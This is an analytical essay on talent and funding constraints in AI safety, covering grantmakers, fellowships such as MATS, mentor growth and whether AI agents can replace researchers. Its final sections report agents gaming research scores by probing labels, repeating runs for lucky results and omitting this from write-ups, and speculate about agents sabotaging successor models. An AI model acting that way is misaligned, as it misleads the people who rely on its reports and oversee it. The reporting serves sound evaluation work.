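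The reader who put the field at about 1,400 people divided that by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would look after about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and need no grants. The Coefficient grantmaker who thought the total too low replied that the relevant number is how many people could be working in the field if someone funded them. Renewals can also take real work, because grantmakers help grantees make key hires and improve their plans. The reader was unconvinced, since almost anybody might count as a potential worker. The ratio suggests that looking after existing grantees shouldn't fill a grantmaker's year, but it can't be used to estimate how long it takes to create a new organisation.

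### Why funders don't simply hire more grantmakers

Coefficient can be short of grantmakers even when many people apply. Muehlhauser explained that it won't hire people below its bar for a role and routinely makes fewer hires than it planned, partly to save its managers' time. In May 2026, Coefficient extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs because it had too few applications. It later told rejected applicants that it had received over 1,500, and some readers concluded that the shortage was imaginary.

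Alexander had heard from Hazell that the scarce people were relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Muehlhauser partly disagreed, because several of the team's successful grantmakers had come straight from university. But Coefficient can only hire as many such people as its managers can supervise, so its shortage of grantmakers is partly a shortage of managers, much like the shortage of mentors that keeps junior researchers out.

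Hazell suggests that funders are also slow to trust new grantmakers with large sums. A busy manager may struggle to check a grantmaker's judgement of a founder, whereas a research organisation can review a new researcher's paper before publication. Even so, Hazell thinks Coefficient has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly. The need for training may also limit how fast teams can grow. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and a team that grows much faster may not have enough experienced people to train new hires.

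Most of this evidence comes from people with an interest in the answer. Muehlhauser's article is a job advertisement, Hazell had just moved from one funder to another, and 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed about three years of writing on hiring needs and warned that the part on grantmaking relied heavily on Coefficient's staff. Favaloro's comment deserves more weight because it partly weakens the case for hiring. The closure of the governance call is also fairly good evidence, since a funder with spare staff would have had less reason to turn applicants away.

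### Founders and managers

Organizations that receive large grants need more managers. Kairos, a field-building group that supports university clubs, had three employees until spring 2026. It then raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years of work. It had doubled in size in six months, planned to double again in the next six, and was recruiting for ten roles. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is using a three-year, $68 million grant to roughly triple its capacity.

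Zurek found no solid data on whether the field has too few founders, and guessed that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year. Incubators, which help people start organisations, hadn't published anything about a lack of promising founders either. One incubator, Catalyze Impact, produced 11 new organisations from a single cohort. That suggests founders will come forward if someone supports them, but one cohort is too little evidence to show how many of their organisations will last or do useful work.

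There are still reasons to expect a shortage. In most companies, the person in charge gets more pay and status than the specialists, but Zurek argues that a founder in AI safety takes on more risk and responsibility than a researcher for little extra reward. Incubators and funders also look for credibility, which people usually gain by doing research, so researchers are often asked to become managers whether or not they are good at managing. The shortage can be hard to see from outside because a researcher may take over out of duty when a leader leaves.

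Muehlhauser says a shortage of founders is another bottleneck, but one that grantmakers can ease by spending more time looking for them, including outside their own networks. Coefficient Giving has since opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. Coefficient thinks many staff at frontier companies could do more good by starting their own projects.

The evidence on operations staff is somewhat better, though still mostly anecdotal. Operations staff handle contracts, pay, hiring and the running of programmes. Organisations can usually find accountants and lawyers outside the field, but have more trouble filling posts such as head of operations or programme manager, for which they want someone who knows the field and shares its aims. Zurek's interviews with five senior operations professionals, along with other unpublished data, suggest that senior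 operations posts are especially hard to fill. Employers mostly find committed juniors or experienced people with little commitment to the mission. Leaving such a post empty can stop an organisation from hiring several researchers.

People who run training programmes report that an advertisement for a non-research role can attract hundreds of applicants, but that at most five meet the core requirements. Those requirements may be part of the problem. One of Zurek's readers objected that environmental, labour and health movements have trained organisers for decades, and that AI safety employers may be looking in the wrong places.

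Research managers, who help researchers plan and finish their projects, are scarce too. They don't need to be outstanding researchers, so some people training for research might achieve more in this role. But few programmes prepare people for it. About 2,000 to 2,500 fellows are expected to finish research fellowships in 2026, compared with around 300 people across about seven programmes for all other roles.

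A research field needs more researchers than managers, so this ratio of roughly seven or eight to one doesn't prove a shortage on its own. It is stronger evidence when combined with the hiring reports. The research fellowships select mainly for research ability, and people whose strength is running projects have few other ways to gain experience that employers will trust.

### Ways to place money faster

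Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Much of this will go to causes other than AI safety, but 80,000 Hours thinks that even doubling AI safety funding from its 2026 level would require dozens more grantmakers.

Temporary assessors are the most tested remedy. Lightcone Commons, a platform that brings donors and assessors together, builds on software that has helped distribute over $100 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. Donors can decide for themselves or follow an assessor they trust. Assessors receive 2 per cent of the money they allocate for donors, so someone trusted with $5 million would earn $100,000. The platform takes another 3 per cent.

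If two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round, so a donor who gives $3 million would pay three times as much as one who gives $1 million. This reduces the incentive to hold back and let others pay. But the fee rewards assessors for winning donors' confidence, which will improve grants only if donors check how earlier recommendations turned out. The platform keeps records so that they can. The platform also suits existing groups better than projects that still need a founder.

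In regranting, a funder gives individuals their own budgets and lets them choose recipients. Manifund, an online funding platform, has done this for AI safety. Regranting removes most of the approval process and uses what regrantors already know about people in their part of the field. Their closeness to those people also makes favouritism more likely, so regranting is best suited to small sums.

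One reader of Muehlhauser's article proposed a kind of apprenticeship in which beginners would make very small grants, and those who did well would get larger budgets and eventually full-time jobs. Funders would see people's judgement in practice before trusting them with millions, and could offer the apprenticeship to applicants who had narrowly missed a job. But a small grant takes almost as much legal and administrative work as a large one, and good results may take years to appear. Funders would probably have to judge apprentices mainly on their written reasoning, which would be available much sooner.

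Funders could also lower their bar for hiring grantmakers. Whether they should depends on how much value the money would lose by waiting, since unspent money can still be granted next year. Suppose a candidate would place $30 million this year, but in grants only three-quarters as valuable as usual. Hiring them would do as much good as $22.5 million of normal grants. If a year's delay reduces the money's value by a fifth, waiting for a better grantmaker is slightly better, at $24 million. If delay reduces it by two-fifths, waiting is worth only $18 million. Funders who expect very powerful AI within a few years should lean towards assuming the larger loss, as should those with a long queue, since money that waits this year may well wait next year too.

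This calculation leaves out the risk that a weaker grant will do harm. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that provoked a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach. One of Muehlhauser's readers said Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI looks fairly terrible in hindsight. A lower bar is therefore easier to defend for renewals and modest research projects than for political campaigns or new organisations that could speed up AI development.

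## How newcomers become researchers, and why places run short

Most newcomers enter the field through a series of courses and fellowships, each harder to join than the last. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 forum post, divides the series into four stages. Anyone can begin with self-study, a reading group or a weekend hackathon. Introductory courses such as BlueDot Impact's then teach the main ideas. In programmes such as SPAR, which is remote and part-time, people try a first research project under a mentor. Competitive full-time fellowships such as MATS and Astra come last and can lead straight to a job.

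Many people skip stages. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine late-stage fellowships. Only 12 per cent listed an earlier fellowship, though people are less likely to list less prestigious ones.

In autumn 2026, MATS fellows spent ten weeks mainly in Berkeley or London, working with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and elsewhere. They received $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and free housing and meals. Fellows do original research. In Anthropic's own fellowship, for example, some fellows studied a model with a preference for owls. It generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, even though the numbers were unrelated to owls.

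Over 80 per cent of the fellows in Anthropic's first cohort produced papers, and more than 40 per cent then joined the company full-time, according to its announcement of the *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*. A company with its own fellowship can watch candidates work for months before hiring them.

### How hard it is to get in

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, an unsigned analysis of its admissions data, describes the process. A language model screened out clearly unsuitable applicants. Language models then graded the rest, and the roughly 600 with the best scores could apply to particular mentors. The mentors gave work tests or interviews, then ranked the people they wanted.

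That is an acceptance rate of about 5.5 per cent. Kidd (2025), who helps run MATS, reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the rate was 33 per cent in summer 2022, MATS's first round of open applications. Kidd put the summer 2025 rate at 4.3 per cent of everyone who started an application, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage. Other programmes are at least as selective. Pivotal gives its rate as 3.5 per cent in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, and Zurek found rates below 3 per cent at many fellowships while researching *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

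Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on a MATS application that ended without an offer: 4 on the general form, 13 on questions from individual mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. If each of the 600 finalists in summer 2026 spent 20 hours applying, the total was 12,000 hours, a quarter of the time that 120 fellows work in a ten-week programme. Applicants can save some of that effort by reusing their answers elsewhere, as yeedrag recommends.

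Fellows still have to find jobs in the field when their programmes end. The 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that Zurek expected to finish in 2026 outnumber the roughly 1,100 people McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. If 80 per cent of them stayed, as MATS reports for its older alumni, 1,600 to 2,000 newcomers would need jobs in a single year. The mismatch is smaller than these figures suggest, because some fellows attend more than one programme and McAleese's count was too low. But Kidd estimates that the number of researchers in the field grows by only about 25 per cent a year. Unless jobs grow much faster, the share of fellows who stay will fall.

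### What alumni figures can show

MATS says that 80 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety organisations that are still active. In an earlier MATS survey, in 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes responded, or 46 per cent of them. Of these, 49 per cent were employed or interning in alignment and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, which adds up to a similar share.

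More than half the alumni did not reply, and people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. The true share working in alignment could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of those who did not reply worked in it, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. A later survey, in 2025, received 123 replies, and MATS warns in its analysis that enthusiastic and successful alumni were more likely to take part.

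Clay also found that about 80 per cent of alumni of the nine fellowships still worked in AI safety. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Clay judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety and saw only people who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. About 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, had taken jobs at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Another 11 per cent took a further fellowship, so finishing one of these programmes doesn't always lead to a job.

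MATS picks people who are already keen and able, so even a perfectly accurate figure would not show how many entered the field because of the programme. MATS explained in a 2024 report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, that ten weeks is too short to teach most of the necessary skills, so it prefers applicants who are "90 percent of the way there". Many of them might have entered the field without it. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort what they would otherwise have been doing, 24 per cent mentioned alignment research without a mentor and 21 per cent a job at an unrelated technology company.

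In the 2024 survey of alumni, 68 per cent had published alignment research during or after MATS, and 78 per cent said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without it. People are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, but these answers are at least some evidence that MATS made a difference.

A better test would compare the people MATS barely accepted with those it barely rejected. If 80 per cent of the first group and 55 per cent of the second worked in AI safety three years later, the programme would have raised that share by about 25 percentage points for people near the cut-off. MATS could run this test because its mentors rank applicants and put some on a waiting list.

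### What employers told MATS

In late 2025, John Teichman conducted interviews for MATS with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their main complaint was a shortage of senior researchers to supervise juniors, even where there was money for more staff. Organisations therefore look for people who can choose their own projects and do useful work almost immediately, and reject juniors who might be just as good after a year of help.

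An employer who would be badly hurt by a hiring mistake also wants strong evidence about a candidate. Interviewees gave most weight to having worked with the person, or to praise from a colleague whose judgement they trusted. They gave little weight to academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships matter so much partly because they give a newcomer a mentor whom employers know.

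Even with people free to supervise new staff, some large organisations could not get approval for more posts. Frontier companies mostly use their own engineers to fill jobs that put safety research into products. Those jobs require experience of working with large, complicated code, which outsiders have few chances to get.

These findings are impressions from conversations, and MATS did not count how often each view came up. It chose the organisations itself and held few interviews about governance. MATS also trains the people these employers hire, so it benefits if readers believe training is scarce. The reported shortage of supervisors is still credible, because employers gain nothing obvious from admitting they can't take on promising juniors.

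### Three types of researcher

MATS divides researchers into three types, which it introduced in the 2024 report after 31 interviews. An Iterator runs experiments quickly and uses each result to choose the next experiment. A Connector is an original thinker who links theory with experiments and can start a new line of research. An Amplifier understands the research but is most useful managing people and projects and explaining the work to others. Most experienced researchers combine these strengths to some degree.

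In 2024, safety teams at frontier companies mostly wanted Iterators, because they had long lists of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff, usually founded by a Connector to pursue one idea, also mostly wanted Iterators. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers more, because their founders could no longer manage everyone. Hardly anyone wanted a Connector, even though many applicants to MATS hoped to become one.

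By late 2025, employers still wanted Iterators most, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over routine experiments. Demand for Amplifiers had also grown, especially in governance. Teichman thought companies would increasingly look for someone between an Iterator and a Connector, or at least an Iterator with exceptional judgement about which experiments are worth running.

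These forecasts are shaky. The people MATS interviewed in 2024 disagreed about future needs, and Teichman had not formally checked how well the earlier report held up. Asking existing organisations is also a problem, which one reader compared to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation built around one person's idea has no vacancy for somebody with a different idea, but the field might gain a lot if that person started another organisation. MATS similarly suggested in 2025 that people who set new research agendas may be worth more to the field than extra staff for existing agendas.

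The shift also makes it risky to train people for today's vacancies. After its 2024 interviews, MATS decided to favour Iterators, partly because they are easier to identify and place. If demand moves towards Connectors, as employers expect, some people who trained as Iterators will graduate into a worse market, like the biomedical students who enrolled during the NIH boom.

### How fast the number of mentors can grow

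The worked example earlier took the number of mentors as given. The following one lets them train their successors. Its numbers are illustrative too.

Each mentor trains two people a year, and 80 per cent of them stay in the field. A quarter of those who stay become mentors three years after their training. Each mentor therefore adds 2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 new mentors for every year of training, after a three-year wait. Meanwhile 10 per cent of mentors leave each year. If *S*(*t*) is the number of mentors in year *t*, then

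*S*(*t*+1) = 0.9·*S*(*t*) + 0.4·*S*(*t*−2)

If the number of mentors is multiplied by *g* every year in the long run, then *g*³ = 0.9*g*² + 0.4, which gives *g* ≈ 1.185. The number of mentors therefore grows by about 18.5 per cent a year and doubles in about four years. If a field has 100 mentors now, it had about 71 two years ago. Next year it will lose 10 and gain 28 or 29 trained by those 71.

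| Change to the example | Growth in mentors per year |
|---|---|
| None | 18.5% |
| People become mentors after two years | 22.6% |
| People become mentors after five years | 13.8% |
| 60 per cent stay in the field | 13.3% |
| 90 per cent stay in the field | 20.8% |
| Half of those who stay become mentors | 34.3% |
| Each mentor trains three people equally well | 27.1% |

Keeping more people would raise growth only modestly, because 80 per cent already stay. The number of mentors would stop growing only if that share fell to 20 per cent. Getting more of those who stay to become mentors would raise growth far more. Training three people instead of two would also help, as long as each still got enough attention. If the extra trainee meant that only a sixth of those who stay became mentors, growth would fall back to 18.5 per cent.

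Larger stipends don't change any of these numbers directly. If MATS doubled its stipend, more people would apply, but the same mentors would train the same number of fellows and the acceptance rate would fall. In the example, where 100 mentors train 200 people a year, ten-week stipends at $5,000 a month cost about $2.3 million in total. Doubling them would cost as much again without training anyone else. Low pay doesn't seem to keep most fellows away, either. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have attended unpaid, and MATS had already cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after feedback from alumni.

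Stipends are still necessary for people without savings, and cutting them too far would exclude good candidates. Spending on other things can also speed up growth. A grant that supports a fellow between the programme and a job may raise the share of fellows who stay in the field, and paying for assistants may let a mentor train a third person properly.

In practice, the shortage seems to involve more than a lack of willing mentors. Kidd reports that applications to mentor at MATS are growing by about 50 per cent a year, much faster than the number of mentors in the example. MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent for winter 2026. It could offer more places now by accepting more of these applicants, but whether that would help depends on how good their projects and supervision are. Alumni said the least useful mentors were generally those who had little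 time or experience.

Mentors also supervise fewer people than they did. In the winter of 2023–24, 20 MATS mentors took 63 fellows, or about three each. In 2026, MATS placed about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. Several mentors may share a fellow, so the ratios aren't fully comparable, but they suggest that mentoring time grows more slowly than the number of mentors.

### Good candidates lost by chance

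When a programme accepts about 1 applicant in 20, small errors in judging applicants decide who gets in. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how well applications predicted mentors' later ratings of their fellows on research, domain skill, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows, everything MATS had recorded about the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. No single feature predicted ratings well in every cohort.

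These figures come from accepted fellows only. Applications probably predict better across the whole pool, where people differ more. But fitting several features to about 60 people makes the prediction look better than it is. Applications also predicted little in the summer 2026 data. Among 87 applicants who took a work test designed by Anthropic, the correlation between written application score and test result was only 0.05. This group was also highly selected, and it was too small to rule out a modest relation.

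Suppose that ability follows a bell curve among a programme's 2,200 applicants, and that the programme's scores explain a quarter of the variation in it. If the programme takes the 120 people with the highest scores, it accepts only about 30 of the 120 best applicants and rejects the other 90 or so. Those it accepts are still much better than average, so selection is worth doing. MATS's interviews and work tests should help it identify more of the best applicants, at least among those who get that far.

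MATS found some of them by making exceptions. In summer 2026 it advanced 14 people with low overall scores because they had done very well in a coding test. Mentors ranked 5 of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the usual way. Another 14 applicants had failed the scoring stage but were trainees of Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Mentors ranked more than half of these trainees, mostly through Nanda's separate selection process. The groups are too small to settle much, but the results fit what employers told Teichman, which is that someone who has seen a person work knows things that a form doesn't show.

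People who reapply also tend to do better. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-timers. Some had probably improved, but people who came close the first time may also be more likely to return.

### Why some rejected applicants stop believing the appeals

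MATS's advertisement for autumn 2026 calls AI risk one of the world's "most urgent and talent-constrained challenges". Someone who spends 22 hours answering such an appeal and then gets a form letter may reasonably wonder whether the appeal was sincere. Under Zurek's article, one rejected applicant wrote that the industry doesn't want to fix its talent problem and prefers people with Western credentials. Another reader complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to everyone are for technical people.

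Even people who have completed a training programme can become discouraged. In the 2024 survey, one MATS alumnus wrote that they had applied for AI safety jobs for years and were starting to doubt whether it was worthwhile. Pivotal acknowledges that low acceptance rates can demotivate people, but argues that many should apply anyway because their chances may be better than average.

Nobody has measured how many capable people leave for this reason. The complaints come from people who chose to comment, some of whom may have been unsuitable. The appeals may also be sincere, since the field lacks supervisors rather than applicants. Recruiters could avoid much of the resentment by naming the jobs they can't fill and publishing their acceptance rates next to the appeal.

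One of Kidd's readers expects more serious trouble from recruiting widely and filtering later. The reader argues that this creates a large group who feel that the field owes them a place, and that some of them will learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, which would make every test less reliable. Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years without much pressure from rejected applicants to lower it, but acknowledged that the pressure might grow.

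### What could be fixed

Better rejection letters would be the cheapest improvement. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* draws on letters from more than 20 programmes. Almost all advised people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which doesn't help applicants who have already finished its courses. A few gave almost no guidance. ML4Good, which runs introductory camps, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant, including overqualified people who might teach instead.

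Programmes could also share lists of strong candidates they had no room for, and somebody is already building a database for this. Zurek found that several fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so a list could fill some empty places. It would also spare good applicants from starting again each time. But programmes may not trust each other's judgement, data protection law may restrict what they can share, and busy staff would have to keep the list up to date. Application scores predict performance poorly, so a list should record who narrowly missed out without ranking them precisely.

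Employers told Teichman that they would value a structured evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering judgement, speed, communication and independence. These evaluations would turn private endorsements into something that employers who don't know the mentor could use. But mentors would have to be willing to write that a fellow is average, and employers would have to learn how generous each mentor is. That would be hard when a mentor has only one fellow per cohort, because employers would have few evaluations to compare. The evaluations would not help people who never got a fellowship, and might put them further behind.

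Some organisations proposed four-week work trials and thought these would let them screen four or five times as many people. Shortening a twelve-week project to four weeks only triples the number, so the organisations must also expect each person to need less of a mentor's attention. Other interviewees wanted longer trials, because three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Four weeks may be enough to rule out a poor match for a junior post, but it is too short to show whether someone can work independently. Trials are also hardest for people who would have to leave a job to attend.

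These measures mostly help programmes choose better among the people who apply. Training research managers could create more places, because a good manager frees the mentor to concentrate on judging the research. Someone who helped write MATS's 2024 report estimated that one new manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. That is a guess, and the number probably depends on how much senior judgement each project needs. If managers enabled every mentor in the example to train three people as well as each now trains two, growth would rise from 18.5 to 27.1 per cent.

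Recruiting people who are already senior in other fields could shorten the wait. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists two new programmes of this kind: an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Someone who has run a research group for ten years needs to learn the subject but already knows how to supervise. If such people can mentor after one year instead of three, they will add places sooner than new graduates would.

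## Whether money can buy research from AI systems instead

A newcomer takes years to become a mentor, but an organisation can rent AI agents immediately. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, for example by writing code, running it and fixing errors. If agents can do a researcher's work, money buys research labour directly, and research is then limited by whatever agents can't supply.

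Suppose a project takes a researcher 1,000 hours, of which 800 go to coding and running experiments and 200 go to choosing the question, designing the experiments, and interpreting and checking the results. If agents take over the 800 hours, the researcher can finish five projects in the time one used to take. More computing power won't raise that number, because each project still needs 200 hours of human judgement. If checking the agents' work adds 100 hours per project, the number falls to about 3.3.

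Heavy use of agents is also expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. The top tenth of its researchers each use more than $7,000 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay. By the earlier estimate, a safety researcher costs a company $400,000 to $600,000 a year, or about $1,600 to $2,400 per working day. A nonprofit whose staff used agents as heavily as that top tenth would spend roughly three or four times as much on agents as on people, and could be short of money again.

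### How well agents do each step

Agents are strongest at coding and running experiments. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time barely changed, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

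Agents do worse on companies' everyday work than on benchmarks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, finish 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a time horizon of a few hours, far below METR's 27 hours. The agents succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a finished model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths at an 80 per cent success rate and finds that extrapolations from METR's results are 33 times what OpenAI measured internally. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than a benchmark.

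There is less evidence that agents can choose what to study. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments and rank them by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then tried to run all 415 experiments. A panel of AI models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only about 5 per cent opened a new direction. The agents' favourites matched the panel's more often than chance, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better choices than the experiment each agent had written down first. The panel's judgements are open to question, since two of its three models had also proposed experiments.

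*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is the most informative test on whole projects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

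The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. They then tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The graders knew an AI had written the papers. There were only two papers, though a second model repeated nearly all the same failures on one of them.

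*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test with a clearer target. Two models each had 3,000 hours on AI chips to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable mentioned them only in passing. A person therefore had to check everything, which used up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

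Newer models have since replaced the ones in these two tests. Two of the newer models did better on Epoch's task, but they had probably seen the human method in training, and they still didn't fully match it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

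### Agents that did alignment research

Agents have done much better on alignment problems with a numerical score. In spring 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

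Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. If the two people worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, their time cost about $17,000, so the two efforts cost about the same. The agents did better by working about seven times as many hours in fewer days.

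When the researchers checked the results on new data, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the top methods on a commercial-scale Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. An agent could change one answer, resubmit and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Other agents ran the code in the coding problems to learn which answers were right, ignoring the weak teacher. The researchers patched some of these loopholes, and the agents found more.

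Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a broader test in August, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their AI agents tried to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery of the user, in small open models. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods. They could see how each method scored on several benchmarks, but another benchmark was hidden from them. The best methods improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to larger models.

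For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts per fault, while the researchers saw no results before submitting. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the test for preserving the model's abilities and scored above zero. Researchers might well have fixed that if they had been allowed a second attempt.

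That test of abilities could also miss a fall of around 10 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, so part of the safety improvement may have made the models less useful.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day, though the chips for training cost extra. At these prices, an organisation with a good benchmark has little reason to pay a person to search for methods that raise the score. Anthropic ran both experiments and sells the model that did the work, but it reported the cheating and the failed transfer as well as the successes.

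### Whether judgement becomes scarcer or headcount stops mattering

Many employers expect agents to make experienced people more valuable. Hiring managers told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of agents than juniors do, because they notice and correct badly designed code. Juniors often accept such code, which someone then has to rewrite. The managers expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years.

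The automated experiments partly support this. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. Current models seem poor at this. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

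Others expect agents to take over the remaining steps too. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI has already automated a major part of AI development by taking over coding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it could also work on alignment. If it could, a funder might buy a thousand researchers' worth of work without recruiting anyone, and a field of 2,000 people would have little advantage over one of 500. OpenAI's staff still set its research priorities and judge the results.

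The disagreement is largely about whether volume can replace judgement. Wen and colleagues suggest that good taste may matter less if agents can try many different ideas and keep whatever works. In their experiment, agents did much better when people assigned each one a different starting direction. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving agents human ideas to start from, perhaps because their agents began with a thorough review of earlier research. Both experiments had a score that showed which ideas worked. Without such a score, experienced people have to read all the results and decide which to believe.

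### The difficulty of trusting the results

If an agent invents a bad way to make models faster, engineers find out when they use it. A bad alignment method may be harder to detect, because the behaviour it should prevent might appear only in situations nobody has tested. The agent may also have the fault it is studying. If it has learned to produce whatever reviewers reward, it may produce convincing alignment research that doesn't work. An agent with its own aims could deliberately leave a weakness in its successor.

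Chen and colleagues avoided the worst of this by choosing faults that benchmarks can measure. A monitor also read the agents' code before each run, and later checks found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly repeated runs in hope of a lucky score. None of the methods they reported came from confirmed cheating. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and both the agents and the code monitor were Claude Opus 4.8. Another Claude model ran and graded the behavioural tests. Every check could therefore have missed a problem that Claude models tend to overlook.

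This matters more as AI systems begin to train their successors. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released. The score came from automated tests, so it is weak evidence about faults those tests weren't designed to find.

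Partial remedies include rerunning the best methods on data no agent has touched, as Wen and colleagues did, and using models from different companies as checkers. A computer can verify a mathematical proof whoever wrote it, which is partly why Resolution's founders favour theory, but a person still has to decide whether the theorem describes a real AI system. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people use agents on problems with no score. If agents find that solution, though, people will have tested it only on problems where they already knew the right answers.

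### What this means for training juniors

If judgement is becoming scarcer, programmes should spend less time teaching people to run experiments and more on teaching them to design evaluations and find faults in agents' work. Employers may be tempted to replace juniors with agents, because agents are cheap and don't need careers. That would save mentors' time now but leave fewer mentors later. In the earlier model of mentor growth, halving the number of people each mentor trains cuts growth from 18.5 to about 7 per cent a year. Researchers may also need to do some routine work themselves before they can tell when an agent has done it badly.

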